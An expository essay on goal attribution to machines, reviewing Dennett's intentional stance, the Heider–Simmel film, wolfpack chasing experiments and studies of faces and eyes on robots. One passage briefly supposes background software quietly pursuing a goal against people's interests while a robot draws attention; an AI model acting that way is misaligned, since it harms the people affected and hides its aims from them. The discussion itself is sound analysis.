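# How people attribute goals to machines: agency detection, faces and eyes

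## The claim about faceless software and the terms it uses

People explain much of what others do by their goals, as when they say that a woman is running because she wants to catch the bus. They do the same with animals, and often with machines. Psychologists call this goal attribution, and it takes very little to trigger it. Adults who watch plain triangles move about in a film by Heider and Simmel describe chases and escapes. A machine can therefore look purposeful when it has no goal, or pursue a goal without any outward sign of it. The *asymmetry claim* is that people attribute too few goals and too little threat to software without a face, and too many goals and too much threat to humanoid robots.

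A humanoid robot in an office lobby might turn its head to the door, blink, raise a hand and play a greeting, in the same order every time. If someone holds its arm down, the motor strains and the script continues. A program on a server might have to get a shipment across a border by Friday. If one carrier refuses the booking, the program tries another, and if the port closes, it books rail freight.

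According to the asymmetry claim, a stranger asked which of the two wants something would wrongly pick the robot over the program. The robot's behaviour isn't directed at any outcome, while the program keeps working towards the same outcome by whatever route is open.

The problem with this question is that the stranger can look at the robot, but someone has to describe the program to her, and the description already includes a goal ("tries another"). In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of why people treat AI systems as human-like, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out that an active verb such as "says" presents its subject as an agent, even when the subject is a chatbot. A fair test would show the stranger only what people ordinarily see of such a program, which may be a line on an invoice.

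### The argument in five steps

1. People attribute goals largely from cues they can see: motion, a face, eyes, a body.
2. Humanoid robots have these cues and software lacks them.
3. So people attribute too many goals to humanoid robots and too few to software.
4. The threat people perceive in a machine follows the goals they attribute to it.
5. So people misjudge the risks of AI.

Someone can accept the first two steps and still reject the third, because a program's words, or a news report of what it did, might lead people to attribute goals to it as readily as a face would. The third step also goes beyond a comparison. People might see more purpose in the robot than in the program while attributing too many goals to both, or too few to both. Judging whether they attribute too many requires a standard for how many would be right, and choosing one is a separate problem.

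The conclusion about risk assumes that having a face or body is weak evidence that a machine is dangerous, but the list omits this assumption. A humanoid robot has arms and can hit people. If such robots were more dangerous than software, being warier of them would not be a mistake.

### Looking alive, having a goal, having feelings

Researchers use the key terms here in several senses. Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024) tried to establish a common vocabulary in *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*. 43 researchers put their names to the result, but no definition had everyone's agreement.

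*Perceived animacy* is the visual impression that a moving thing is alive and moves itself. An object that starts moving without being pushed tends to look alive, and Parovel (2023), in *Perceiving animacy from kinematics*, counts this self-propulsion among the strong cues. *Agency detection* is the judgement that something is an agent acting for a goal, or that such an agent caused it. The two are hard to separate in practice because, as *When a Stone Tries to Climb up a Slope* notes, agents are often animate, but each can occur without the other. A householder who finds her back door forced judges that somebody has been in, though nothing is moving. A jellyfish pulsing in a tank looks alive, but few visitors could say what goal it is pursuing.

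Parovel observes that many researchers extend "animacy" to cover intentions as well. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* applies the word to conversational programs, which can seem animate through their voice or style of dialogue. The narrow, visual sense is more useful for the asymmetry claim. In the wide sense, a conversational program would already have one of the cues that software supposedly lacks, and the dispute would be about what "animacy" means.

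*Goal attribution* means explaining or predicting what something does by a particular outcome that the observer thinks it is pursuing. *Perceived agency* is the more general judgment of how able something is to plan, decide and act. Someone may attribute the goal of checkmate to a chess program and think it capable of nothing else. *Perceived experience* is how able people judge something to be to feel, for example, pain or fear. Freire and colleagues stress that competence does not imply feeling. People can say that a homing missile is trying to hit its target without thinking that it feels anything. A face could well make a robot seem more able to feel without changing the goals people attribute to it, so a study that measures only perceived experience cannot settle a question about goal attribution.

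### Goals without a human mind

*Anthropomorphism* is attributing human characteristics, including mental ones, to something that is not human. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) includes humanlike motivations, intentions and emotions. *Making Meaning* defines it to include any attribution of beliefs, desires or intentions to nonhuman things. That is too broad here, because it would make "the program is trying to win" anthropomorphic by definition. People commonly use the word for a mistake, so anyone who attributed a goal to software would seem to be making one.

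The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a way to attribute goals to something without assuming it has a human mind. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagined a distant planet whose inhabitants move about, multiply and react to events, but are otherwise unlike people. An observer who assumes that natural selection has fitted them to their surroundings can work out what they need and what they can detect, and so predict what they will do. Dennett called this a "conceptually innocent" kind of anthropomorphising, in which the observer attributes rationality, perception and action to them but not human hopes and foibles. Children may learn to attribute goals before they attribute mental states. The editorial *Animacy in cognition* summarises an article by Torabian and Grossman that discusses how children learn to see movements as goal-directed and eventually explain them by beliefs or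 desires.

Dennett's *intentional stance* is the method of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. His main example was a chess computer. An opponent could take the physical stance and trace the electrical inputs through the whole machine, which would work in principle but is hopeless in practice. She could take the design stance and follow the program's instructions, much as a typist knows that a bell will ring near the margin. By 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers to predict this way. She could still work out the best move, given the aim of checkmate and the machine's information about the board, and expect the machine to make it. This prediction fails if the machine plays badly, but it is often the only one available.

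A loose version of the intentional stance would work on anything. For example, someone could correctly predict that a lectern will stay put by saying that it "wants" to stay where it is. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, ruled the lectern out because everybody already knew what it would do, so the stance added no predictive power.

A person can take the stance without holding any view of what is inside the machine. Datteri (2025) points out in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* that people can ascribe beliefs to a robot without thinking that those beliefs exist, and that few studies of human–robot interaction have set out to ask people whether they think so. Someone who says "It wants to get past me" may be predicting where the robot will roll or expressing an opinion about its mind.

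*Over-attribution* means attributing more goals than a stated standard supports, and *under-attribution* means attributing fewer. Predictive success is one candidate for the standard, since Dennett held that people are free to adopt the intentional stance but that whether it works is an objective fact. This standard also makes goal attribution a matter of degree. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a forum post on AI safety, advises readers to stop debating whether a system will "be an agent" and to ask how much sense it makes to consider it one, given the available information.

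### Threat and eeriness

*Perceived threat* is the harm people expect from a machine, whether to their safety, to jobs and resources, or to the sense that humans are distinctive. Eeriness is unease at how something looks or moves, which people can feel without expecting harm. A waxwork can be eerie although everybody knows it will not move. A gas leak is threatening without being eerie, and it has no goal, so threat should not be tied too closely to goals. Researchers plot eeriness against human likeness as the "uncanny curve", and Złotowski, Proudfoot and Bartneck (2013) asked in *More Human Than Human* whether the curve really matters. Confusing the two reactions would make the asymmetry claim look stronger than it is, because robots that people only find eerie would be counted as robots they fear.

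### Four machines

A thermostat has no face and does not travel, so it gives no impression of life. People can still attribute a goal to it. If they say it "wants" the room at 20 degrees, they can predict when the boiler will stop. But this goal has little content, because nothing in the mechanism is specifically about heat. Dennett remarked that the same mechanism, connected to other equipment, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* adds a condition of unity. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to different sensory inputs, and no single mechanism accounts for just those behaviours. Saying that the animal wants food unites them in a way that physiology does not. In a simple thermostat, one switching mechanism produces all the behaviour, so describing the mechanism works as well as naming a goal. The shipping program,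 with its carriers and trains, is more like the animal.

A robot vacuum cleaner can look alive without a face because it moves itself and turns away from chair legs. But its looks are a poor guide to its goals. One model wanders and changes direction when it bumps into something, while another maps the flat and returns to the patch it missed. Someone watching may find them equally lively, but "it is going back for the hallway" helps predict only what the model with the map will do. Sticking a pair of eyes on either model doesn't change its route. The first step of the argument depends on whether the eyes lead people to attribute more goals to it.

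A chatbot has no body, but it produces sentences, including some about what it wants. Dennett writes that the ability to put desires into words "opens the floodgates of desire attribution". Nobody could credit a speechless creature with a desire as specific as wanting a two-egg mushroom omelet and a half bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. Freire and colleagues coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in wording that resembles human talk, as people see faces in clouds. The sentence "I would love to help" can lead people to attribute both a goal and a feeling to a chatbot, but it is weak evidence of the feeling.

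A trading program doesn't even produce words. It places and cancels orders, and the people it affects see prices. Yet people can predict its general behaviour well by attributing a goal to it. Dennett said that we cannot use the intentional stance to predict exactly what human stock traders will buy and sell, but we can predict with high confidence that a particular trader will not buy utilities today. Similarly, someone who knows that a program has to sell a large holding without depressing the price can expect it to sell in small lots, but cannot predict the minute of each sale.

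### Conversational and background software

The chatbot and the trading program are both faceless, and a claim about "software" does not distinguish between them. *Conversational software* is software that people interact with by talking or writing to it. *Background software*, such as a trading program or an agent working on a network, acts without conversing with the people it affects.

Whether a program is conversational or background software depends on how a person encounters it, so the same code can be both. A language model is conversational software for a customer it answers in a chat window. If it later uses its access to the company's network to move files belonging to people who never exchange a word with it, it is background software for them.

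Chatbots and background software, such as trading programs, both lack the visible cues, but chatbots converse, and conversation may be a stronger cue than a face. People may therefore attribute too many goals to chatbots and too few to background software. Freire and colleagues sort twenty-one concerns about anthropomorphising AI into five groups, and their central worry about chatbots is that people read too much mind into them. The asymmetry claim predicts the opposite error for software in general, but this worry about chatbots is not evidence against the claim for background software. A survey that averaged over both kinds could find no error because the two errors would cancel out.

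Freire and colleagues' category of "agentic tool" is usable for background software. It refers to a system that can pursue specified goals with some autonomy, within objectives and limits that people set. Calling software an agentic tool attributes goals to it without assuming that it has human-like motives.

### The evidence each step needs

To test whether people attribute goals largely from visible cues, an experimenter has to change one cue and keep the behaviour the same, for instance by showing the same movements with and without eyes. A difference would show that eyes matter, but showing that visible cues matter most would require comparing them with words or with a record of what the machine did. Parovel warns that ratings and free descriptions cannot separate automatic visual processing from what viewers work out afterwards, and points to tasks that measure visual performance instead.

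Checking whether robots have the cues and software lacks them mostly means listing the cues each one has. Designers give many programs a name, a voice or a drawn face, and some robots have no face.

To test the claim that people attribute too many goals to robots and too few to software, researchers need to have people judge both kinds of machine when their behaviour is matched. They also need a standard to compare the answers with, and questions that distinguish predictions about what a machine will do from beliefs about its mind.

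A correlation is weak evidence that attributing goals to a machine makes people feel threatened by it, since they may become frightened of the machine first and attribute goals to it afterwards. A better study would change what people believe about the machine's goals, keep its appearance the same, and measure threat and eeriness on separate scales.

The last step needs figures from outside psychology on how much harm robots and programs do or could do. It also needs evidence that the goals people attribute to machines affect how they judge that harm. Someone who sees no goal in a trading program may still judge its dangers well because she has read about a market crash.

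## How people see goals in moving shapes

To test whether people need to see a face or a body before they attribute a goal, an experimenter can show them only movement. Psychologists in the early twentieth century had usually shown people faces with no situation around them. Heider and Simmel's *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944) instead presented "situations and activities without the face".

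### The film and its three audiences

Heider and Simmel's film lasts about two and a half minutes and shows a large triangle, a small triangle, a disc and a rectangle with a section that opens and closes like a door. They cut the moving figures from cardboard, laid them on a glass plate and photographed them one frame at a time. The large triangle enters the rectangle and shuts the door. When the other two shapes appear, the large triangle comes out and the triangles collide repeatedly, while the disc goes inside. The large triangle then follows the disc from corner to corner until the disc gets out. It follows the other two shapes twice around the rectangle, then strikes the walls until they break.

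Three groups of undergraduate women each watched the film twice. The first group, of 34, was asked only to write down what happened. Thirty-three described the actions of living things, usually people but in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. In one story, a man has planned to meet a girl, and she comes along with another man. The one woman who otherwise kept to geometric terms called the large triangle "he" near the end and wrote that it broke through the sides after "finding no opening".

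Heider and Simmel told the 36 members of the second group to treat the shapes as people, then asked them questions such as "Why did the two triangles fight?" The answers show how far viewers agreed about the goals, but not whether people attribute goals spontaneously, because the instructions and questions had already introduced the idea of people fighting. Thirty-three wrote that the disc entered the house for protection or to get away from the fighting, and 34 that the large triangle broke the house because it was angry that the others had escaped. Thirty-five called the large triangle aggressive or something similar. They agreed less about the cause of the fight. Half saw two men fighting over a woman, while 11 attributed the fight to the large triangle being a bully.

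The 44 viewers in the third group saw the film backwards and also had to treat the shapes as people. All but two did, but their stories had little in common. In one, a prisoner escapes from his executioner, and in another, a husband and wife argue over a child. Running the film backwards keeps the same shapes, speeds and paths, so the agreement in the second group must have come largely from the order of events.

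Heider and Simmel also explained how viewers decide which shape causes a movement. When a triangle and the door move together in contact, their motion doesn't show which is pushing the other. Yet every viewer saw the triangle move the door, even when the film was played in reverse. Heider and Simmel thought this was because the door never moves alone in the film, while the triangles and the disc often do. They expected viewers to see the door push the triangle if the door had moved alone and the triangle had not.

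The same ambiguity arises when one shape moves behind another, since the one in front may be leading or the one behind may be chasing. In the reversed film, nine viewers clearly said who was responsible for the procession around the house. Four said the disc and the small triangle were chasing the large triangle, which they described as timid, cowardly, cautious or in the wrong. Five said the large triangle was leading the others, and described it as a bully, a dictator or a good businessman. All nine saw the same movement, and each chose the goal that fitted the character they already had in mind.

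Heider and Simmel's film shows how little people need in order to attribute a goal, but it can't show that they attribute too many. The cardboard shapes had no goals, but someone had arranged them to depict a chase, so viewers who saw a chase had understood the film. Heider and Simmel said that they were not studying whether the viewers' answers were correct.

One film shown to students at one college is a narrow basis for a general claim, and researchers kept using the same black-and-white film for decades. Ratajska, Brown and Chabris (2020) therefore made 32 new coloured animations for *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* and asked 66 viewers to write narratives about them. The viewers again attributed emotions, intentions and relationships to the shapes without prompting, though how much they did so varied widely between viewers and between animations. Varrier and Finn (2026)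 found that simple visual features influence what looks social, in a pattern that differs from person to person but is stable within each person. The new animations were designed to depict social plots, so viewers' responses to them can't show how often people see goals in movement that nobody planned.

### Speed

The psychologists Gao and Tang rank the cues in movement from lowest to highest: speed on a human timescale, self-propulsion, efficient pursuit of an outcome, and commitment to an intention.

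Plants turn towards the light too slowly for most people to see a purpose in it, but a time-lapse film can make a sunflower look as if it wants the sun. In *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*, Morewedge, Preston and Wegner (2007) tested whether people attribute more mind to things that move at about human speed. They asked 240 people to rate animals, plants and a rock for speed and for how much mind each appeared to have. The closer an animal's perceived speed was to a human's, the more mind people attributed to it. An animal's brain weight did not predict the mind ratings.

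People know more about sloths and hummingbirds than their speed, so the next study used unfamiliar things. Sixty-three students watched nine short films of robots, plastic action figures and an animated rectangle that seemed to follow a circle. Each film had a slow, a medium and a fast version. The medium version roughly matched the pace of human walking, the slow one ran at less than half that speed, and the fast one ran at two and a half to eight times the medium speed. The students attributed the most mind to the targets at medium speed and were especially reluctant to attribute mind to them at the fastest. Morewedge and colleagues suggest that very fast movement made the targets look automated.

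Speeding up a film also makes it shorter and jerkier, so the researchers instead animated a purple blob that oozes down a street eating a stop sign, a car and a bicycle. The blob was identical in every version, but the pedestrians behind it moved at its pace, a third of its pace or 3.3 times its pace. The 94 students who took part attributed the most mind to the blob when the pedestrians kept pace with it, so its speed relative to the people nearby seems to be what matters. The effect was small, accounting for about 4% of the variation in ratings, and was right at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

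Another problem with applying these results to goals is that Morewedge and colleagues averaged ratings of consciousness, intention, thought and intelligence into a single score for mind. A student could rate a speeded-up robot as less conscious and still be sure it was trying to hammer in a nail. The researchers note that all the actions in the nine films were recognisable at every speed.

*Perceiving Animacy 'Right Now'*, a conference abstract, tests separately two judgements that a single score would combine. People did a visual search task while clips played at normal or half speed, then answered a surprise question about the clips. At half speed they were worse at choosing a verb for the interaction they had seen, but no worse at working out which of three trucks a character preferred, which takes more reasoning. If this holds up, a machine that acts much more slowly than people will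 give a weaker immediate impression of what it is doing, but people who attend to its choices can still infer what it prefers.

### Self-propulsion

A shape seems to move itself when it starts moving, speeds up or turns without anything touching it. *When shapes are more than shapes*, a 2023 review, describes this as an impression of hidden energy, because the movement appears to break Newton's laws. Shapes give little impression of life when they move steadily in one direction or change course after a collision. One shape on an empty background is enough for the effect.

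Physical objects can also look alive because of how they move. *The influence of eye position on the animacy impression* (Kawabe, Akiyama and Yokosaka, 2025) describes earlier work in which a moving robot looked more alive when its changes of direction followed a "1/f" pattern than when they were random. In a 1/f pattern, slow changes are large and quick ones are small. Medaka, a type of small fish, will attack a dot that moves this way on a screen beside their tank.

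Something that wanders like this looks alive but doesn't seem to be trying to reach anything. Viewers can tell from self-propulsion which things in a scene could have goals, as they could with the triangles and the door, but they need more information to tell what those goals are.

### Efficient pursuit of an outcome

The extra evidence can come from how a movement fits its surroundings, and babies appear to use it before they can talk. Gergely, Csibra and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, showed one-year-olds an animation in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a large circle. They repeated it until the babies lost interest, then removed the barrier. The small circle made the same jump in one test film and went straight to the large circle in the other.

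Babies tend to look longer at things they don't expect. The first group looked longer at the familiar jump, which was now a detour, than at the new straight path. If they had learned only how the circle moved, the straight path should have surprised them more. A second group, who had seen the circle jump even though the barrier was not in its way, did not look longer at the jump in the test. The first group therefore seems to have expected the circle to reach its goal by the shortest path available.

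In a follow-up, Csibra, Gergely and colleagues (1999) removed cues such as self-started movement and found the same expectation in nine-month-olds. This suggests that the cues do not build on each other in a strict order, since babies who could see efficient pursuit did not also need to see self-started movement.

The researchers call this way of understanding action the teleological stance. It relates an outcome, a movement and the obstacles in between, and anyone who knows two of them can infer something about the third. It requires no view about what the circle believes or feels, so it is a clear case of attributing goals rather than experience, and it comes close to how one would distinguish the robot in the lobby from the shipping program. But unlike the babies, who could see the barrier, customers of a shipping company rarely see which ports are closed to it.

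The results with babies also don't show that adults will notice efficient pursuit in a crowded scene, which the chasing experiments below test. Looking time measured what the babies expected of a circle they were watching, with no competing cue to distract them.

### Commitment to an intention

People who choose between two equally good options usually stick with their choice. In *Intention beyond desire*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied this using navigation games with two equally desirable destinations. When an unexpected drift pushed players off course and made the other destination the better option, they tended to keep heading for the one they had first chosen, whereas a planner that only compared the values of its options would have switched.

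An observer learns more from this kind of persistence than from a preference. If she knows which destination a player has settled on, she can predict where he will go even after his circumstances change. But Cheng and colleagues measured how people act, not whether viewers detect commitment in a moving shape as readily as they detect a chase.

### The wolfpack effect

Parovel warns that free descriptions mix seeing with reasoning, and this applies to Heider and Simmel's viewers because they had unlimited time to write. Researchers avoid the problem with chasing tasks, in which one shape (the "wolf") pursues another (the "sheep") among identical-looking distractors, and the viewer has to find the wolf or escape from it.

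In *The Wolfpack Effect*, Gao, McCarthy and Scholl (2010) studied a false impression of pursuit. They filled a display with white, arrowhead-shaped darts that moved at random. As a green disc moved around the display, every dart kept turning to point at it. The darts' paths did not depend on the disc, but viewers had the impression that a pack was hunting it.

The main control used the same kind of random movement but turned every dart 90 degrees away from the disc. The darts still turned together whenever the disc moved, so coordinated turning alone could not explain a difference between the two displays. In the control display, the darts looked as if they were drifting.

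In the first task, viewers had to detect a real chase. This was harder when the darts pointed at the irrelevant disc, as if hunting it. Viewers were then right 62% of the time, compared with 72% to 75% in the control displays.

In another task, people steered the green disc with a mouse and tried to escape from a white circle that was chasing it. The pursuer had no face, eyes or front, and six identical circles moving at random made it hard to pick out. There were also seven darts, which people were told to ignore. People escaped in 54.4% of trials when the darts were perpendicular to the disc and in only 46.2% when the darts pointed at it. The pursuer was more likely to catch them when the darts, which weren't pursuing anything, seemed to be after them.

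Gao and colleagues then made the pursuer the only white circle on the screen, so that nobody could lose track of it. People also had to avoid touching the darts. They still escaped less often when the darts pointed at them, so confusion about which shape was the pursuer can't fully explain the effect.

A fourth task had no pursuer. The researchers divided the display into four areas, two with darts that pointed at the disc and two with perpendicular darts, and asked people to avoid touching any dart. People spent more time among the perpendicular darts. When the researchers repeated the task with white circles that had two red dots for eyes, people again kept away from the areas where the shapes faced the disc.

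In the version with eyes, every circle had eyes, and the areas differed only in where the eyes pointed. The eyes were two red dots that showed which way a round shape was facing, as an arrowhead would. Plain darts without eyes produced the same avoidance, so the experiment isn't evidence that eyes make shapes seem more threatening. Whether adding eyes to something makes people see more of a mind in it is a separate question.

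### Later tests of the effect

Each of these experiments had between 7 and 14 participants. Small samples are common in vision research, where each person usually completes many trials, but they leave the size of an effect uncertain and provide little information about how people differ. A gap of eight percentage points in escapes could easily be larger or smaller in another sample.

Scholl and other colleagues have since found related effects. In *Animacy & Action* (van Buren, Uddenberg and Scholl, 2016), people used a cursor to collect dots of "food" and did worse when irrelevant darts turned to face the cursor. *Our spatial memory is driven by perceived animacy of simple shapes* (Bownds, 2017) summarises four experiments by van Buren and Scholl in which people playing a matching game remembered the locations of wolfpack animations better than those of control animations. This work extends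 the effect to new tasks, but it isn't an independent check because it shares a senior author with the original.

Šimkovic and Träuble (2014), in *Perceived displacement explains wolfpack effect*, tested 41 students at the University of Cologne and offered a less social explanation. Gao and colleagues had programmed each dart to turn around the notch at its back, but people perceive a dart's centre as further forward. When the tip swings towards the disc, the perceived centre also moves towards the disc. People may have kept away from these darts because the darts seemed to be coming closer.

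Šimkovic and Träuble found that people misplace the centre of a shape in the direction it faces, including the centre of the circles with eyes. When the researchers made the shapes turn around this perceived centre, the avoidance disappeared. They had already had some trouble with the circles, because early participants seemed not to mind collisions much. They added a beep and cite an unsuccessful replication to explain the change.

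This is a serious objection to the task with four areas, and the same explanation could apply to the task in which people had to avoid both the pursuer and the darts. It is less obvious how it would explain the other two results. When people fled from a plain circle among other plain circles, touching a dart did not affect whether they escaped. In the detection task, they were looking for a chase. Šimkovic and Träuble did not rerun those tasks. They also suggest that people may misplace the centre because animals usually move in the direction they face, so their explanation still gives a role to expectations about living things, though not to goals.

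In Kawabe (2025), *Implied object direction from eye location enhances animacy ratings*, 187 people in Japan watched a triangle wander about with two dots for eyes near its tip or near its flat edge. Some rated how much it moved like a live animal, and the rest rated how intentional its movement seemed. Both ratings were higher when the triangle moved in the direction its eyes faced, even when it travelled blunt end first. Kawabe then had 22 people look for a triangle that was chasing a disc, and the position of the eyes did not clearly change how well they found it. His shapes differed from the original ones, since a triangle's tip can point one way while its eyes face another.

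None of these studies is a large, independent repeat of the detection task or of the escape from the plain circle, the two results that matter most for the idea that false cues can hide a real pursuer. A different kind of experiment gives that idea some support. In *Chasing vs. Stalking*, Gao and Scholl (2011) interrupted the wolf's pursuit while participants steered the sheep. Pauses in which the wolf stood still or jiggled on the spot barely hindered detection, but participants had much more trouble when the wolf spent longer stretches moving at random. A pursuer can therefore escape notice through its own behaviour as well as through the distractors around it.

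### From shapes on a screen to software

People can attribute goals without seeing a face, limbs or even a front and back, which is the clearest lesson for the first step of the argument. This supports the asymmetry claim less than it might seem to, because if movement is enough, the lack of a face is not what would make people overlook a program's goals. A robot vacuum cleaner has no face, but people can watch it move, whereas a trading program has no visible movement. This evidence suggests that the relevant difference is between machines people can watch and machines they can't, which puts some faceless machines in the same group as humanoid robots.

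More worryingly, the wolfpack results suggest that people might watch a robot turn its head towards them while a program with no outward signs pursues a goal against their interests. But this is only an analogy, and it is weak in several ways.

The white circle was plain, but it had a visible outline and path, and a viewer who looked at the right spot could see it coming. In *The 'Units' of Perceived Animacy*, van Buren, Gao and Scholl (2016) found that people detect chasing between separate objects. People were worse at noticing a chase when lines joined the chasing disc (the "wolf") and its target (the "sheep") to other discs, making each part of a larger object. The experiments show that people can miss a pursuer they are able to see. With background software the difficulty comes earlier, because a program running on several servers gives people no object to follow.

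The timing also differs. A chase on a screen lasts seconds, and during that time the darts compete with the pursuer for the viewer's attention. A program may place an order in a fraction of a second or rearrange shipments over several weeks, so a robot in the lobby doesn't compete with it for attention in the same way. An experiment on vision can't test whether humanoid robots draw public attention away from software over months or years, because that is a question about news and conversation.

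Viewers of a chase can judge only from the movement, while someone affected by a program may also be able to read its messages or see a record of its actions. People often suspect that someone is behind an event even when they have no such information and can see nothing. The experiment on preferences at half speed suggests that people can still reason about choices when their immediate impression is weaker.

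An experimenter could test the analogy more directly by showing two groups the same record of what a program did, including the routes it tried and the obstacles it met. One group would watch it as a dot moving around barriers at walking pace, and the other would read it as a table of times and transactions. If only the first group could tell what the program was trying to achieve, the lack of visible movement would be a handicap in judging software. If both groups could tell equally well, people's difficulty with background software would have more to do with never seeing the record.

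## Faces and eyes as signs of a mind

People can see one cardboard triangle as chasing another, so they don't need a face to see a goal, though a face might strengthen the impression. Most research on faces measures three other effects, which are easy to confuse. A face can make an object look alive. A figure that looks straight at someone can seem to have more of a mind. A picture of eyes can make people behave as if somebody were watching, even though they don't think the picture can see.

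Evidence for one of these effects isn't evidence for the others. For example, a photocopied pair of eyes on the wall can make someone pay for his coffee without making him believe that the picture has a mind.

### Where a doll's face begins to look alive

Two dots and a line are enough to depict a face. In *The Tipping Point of Animacy*, Looser and Wheatley (2010) asked how much more a face needs to look alive. They matched photographs of 20 dolls, statues and similar faces with photographs of real people, then used software to blend each pair in even steps from the artificial face to the human one.

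Sixty students at Dartmouth College rated 220 of the blends on a scale from definitely alive to definitely not alive. A blend had to be 64% human before it was as likely to look alive as not, rather than the 50% expected if the impression of life simply followed the human share of the picture. When the students scrolled through each series in finer steps and picked the first face that looked alive, it was 67% human on average. Another 46 people rated how realistic the dolls were, and blends made from less realistic dolls needed a larger human share to look alive.

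People also seem to treat the boundary as dividing two categories. In a second experiment, 25 people saw two blends in quick succession and said whether they were the same. Differing blends were always 18 percentage points apart, but people told them apart best when the boundary fell between them. Their sensitivity score, which corrects for any habit of answering "same", was 0.78 there, compared with 0.43 at the human end and 0.27 at the doll end. Blending distorts the images near the middle of a series, which might have made those pairs easier to tell apart. Looser and Wheatley therefore included equally distorted pairs from the doll's side of the middle, and the score for these was only 0.46.

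Looser and Wheatley conclude that people detect faces indiscriminately but are strict about which ones they accept as alive. A waxwork may be more realistic than a cheap doll without seeming any more alive. Many humanoid robots have plain plastic or metal faces that look much less human than a blend that is two-thirds person, so by this standard their faces alone would not make them look alive. However, the students judged still photographs, and a robot's movement could also affect whether it seems alive.

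### Plans and pain

Two months later, some of the students returned to judge whether each face in the same pictures could formulate a plan, could feel pain and had a mind. Among the 25 with usable answers, all three ratings followed the earlier ratings of life very closely, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.96, and the boundary fell in about the same place. *Perceiving Animacy in Own-and Other-Species Faces* suggests that this is because judging a face to be alive implies thoughts, feelings, desires and motivations behind it.

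Another possible explanation is that the students decided whether each picture showed a person or a doll and then answered every other question accordingly, since everybody knows that people make plans and feel pain and that dolls do neither. If so, we can infer little about robots from the close correlations, because a robot, unlike a person or a doll, can plan a route across a room and feel nothing.

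The question about plans comes closest to goal attribution, but still differs from it considerably. A photograph of a face doesn't do anything, so a student who thought the face could formulate a plan couldn't tell what the plan might be.

### How much the eyes contribute

To find out which part of a face makes it look alive, Looser and Wheatley cropped each picture to show only an eye, the mouth, the nose or a patch of skin. Another 27 students rated the fragments and the whole faces. The ratings of the eye alone accounted for 75.3% of the variation in the ratings of whole faces. The mouth added another 5.2%, and the nose and skin did not reliably add to this.

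The eye is the best single guide to whether a face looks alive, but the mouth is nearly as good, and these figures exaggerate the difference. The statistical method adds one feature at a time, and the first feature's total includes any variation that the others could also account for. Ratings of the mouth alone had a correlation of 0.81 with ratings of the whole face, compared with 0.87 for the eye. If the mouth had been the only feature in the analysis, it would have accounted for about two-thirds of the variation.

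Eyes were not enough by themselves either. No fragment scored above 68% for looking alive, even when it came from an unaltered photograph of a person. Looser and Wheatley think people may need to see the whole face, or at least several features together.

Eyes may have a stronger effect on something that moves. Kawabe and colleagues put eyes on the top of a small cube-shaped robot and varied their position. The robot seemed more like a live animal, and more intentional, to people when the eyes were on the side facing its direction of travel than when they were on another side. Its path was generated from random noise, so viewers could not have used a goal to predict where it would go next. By the predictive standard, any destination they saw in its movements would have been an over-attribution. This is some of the better evidence that eyes can encourage people to see purpose where there is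 none, although the robot was not humanoid and viewers rated an impression without naming a goal.

### Looking straight at someone

Direct gaze is a different cue from the presence of eyes. In *The Eyes Are the Windows to the Mind*, Khalid, Deska and Hugenberg compared targets who looked straight at the viewer with targets who looked away. In three of their four studies, they asked people directly how much mind the targets had, and in the fourth they asked how likely the targets were to have one. In all four, people attributed more of a sophisticated, humanlike mind to the targets who looked straight at them.

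Khalid and colleagues attribute the difference partly to people's expectation that someone looking at them was more likely to start an interaction. This expectation seemed to lead them to think about the other's mind. A visitor might react the same way when the robot in the lobby turns its head towards the door. If the expected interaction matters more than the eyes, though, a chatbot that greets its users could have some of the same effect without a face. The four studies varied only gaze, so they can't show which matters more.

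A woman who looks away from the camera has just as much of a mind as one who looks into it. The difference in ratings therefore reflects a bias, and the lower rating is probably the wrong one. With robots, people usually suspect that the higher rating is wrong.

### One robot with three screens

Broadbent, Kumar and colleagues (2013), in *Robots with Display Screens*, tested what a face adds to a working robot. Thirty people, mostly students, met a wheeled healthcare robot three times at the University of Auckland. Each time, it came into the room, introduced itself, said it would like to measure their blood pressure and talked them through putting on the cuff. Only the screen changed, showing an animated human face, the same face in silver with blank holes for eyes, or just the words "healthcare robot". The order varied from person to person.

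After each visit, people rated the robot's agency, which covered thinking, recognising emotions and communicating, and its capacity for experience, which covered pleasure, pain and consciousness. Both ratings were higher with either face than with no face. The human face scored higher than the silver one, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The silver face therefore raised ratings of mind even though it had holes where its eyes should be, and people also found it eerier. Since the two faces differed in their skin as well as their eyes, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the eyes.

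On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated how alive the robot seemed at 20 with no face, 31 with the silver face and 41 with the human face. Even the highest rating was below the midpoint, which fits Looser and Wheatley's finding that people apply a strict standard when judging whether something is alive. It also shows that a face can raise ratings of mind without convincing people that the machine is alive.

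The study used only 30 participants and one robot body, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The participants also saw all three screens and knew the researchers wanted to find out which robot people preferred, so they had reason to look for differences. Someone who met only one version might react less strongly to its face.

An earlier experiment by Gray and Wegner, which Broadbent and colleagues discuss, had a different result for agency. People watched a video of a robot called Kaspar, filmed either from the front, with its face visible, or from behind, with its machinery visible. Those who saw the face thought the robot was more able to feel but no more able to act. The two experiments differ in many ways, including the wording of the questions and whether people met the robot in person. In both, a face raised perceived experience, but its effect on perceived agency, which is closer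 to having goals, is less certain.

### Eyes above an honesty box

The third effect comes from pictures of eyes, not from a machine. In 2005, Haley and Fessler had people play a dictator game, in which one player receives some money and decides how much to give to another. Players gave more when the computer's desktop background showed two stylised eyes, even though the game was anonymous. The usual explanation is that humans evolved to protect their reputations, and that their minds respond to eyes even when they know nobody is looking.

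Bateson, Nettle and Roberts tested the idea outside the laboratory in 2006. They put up pictures of either eyes or flowers in a university tea room where staff paid for drinks through an honesty box. People paid substantially more when the pictures showed eyes. According to *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, eyes that looked directly at the observer had the strongest effect.

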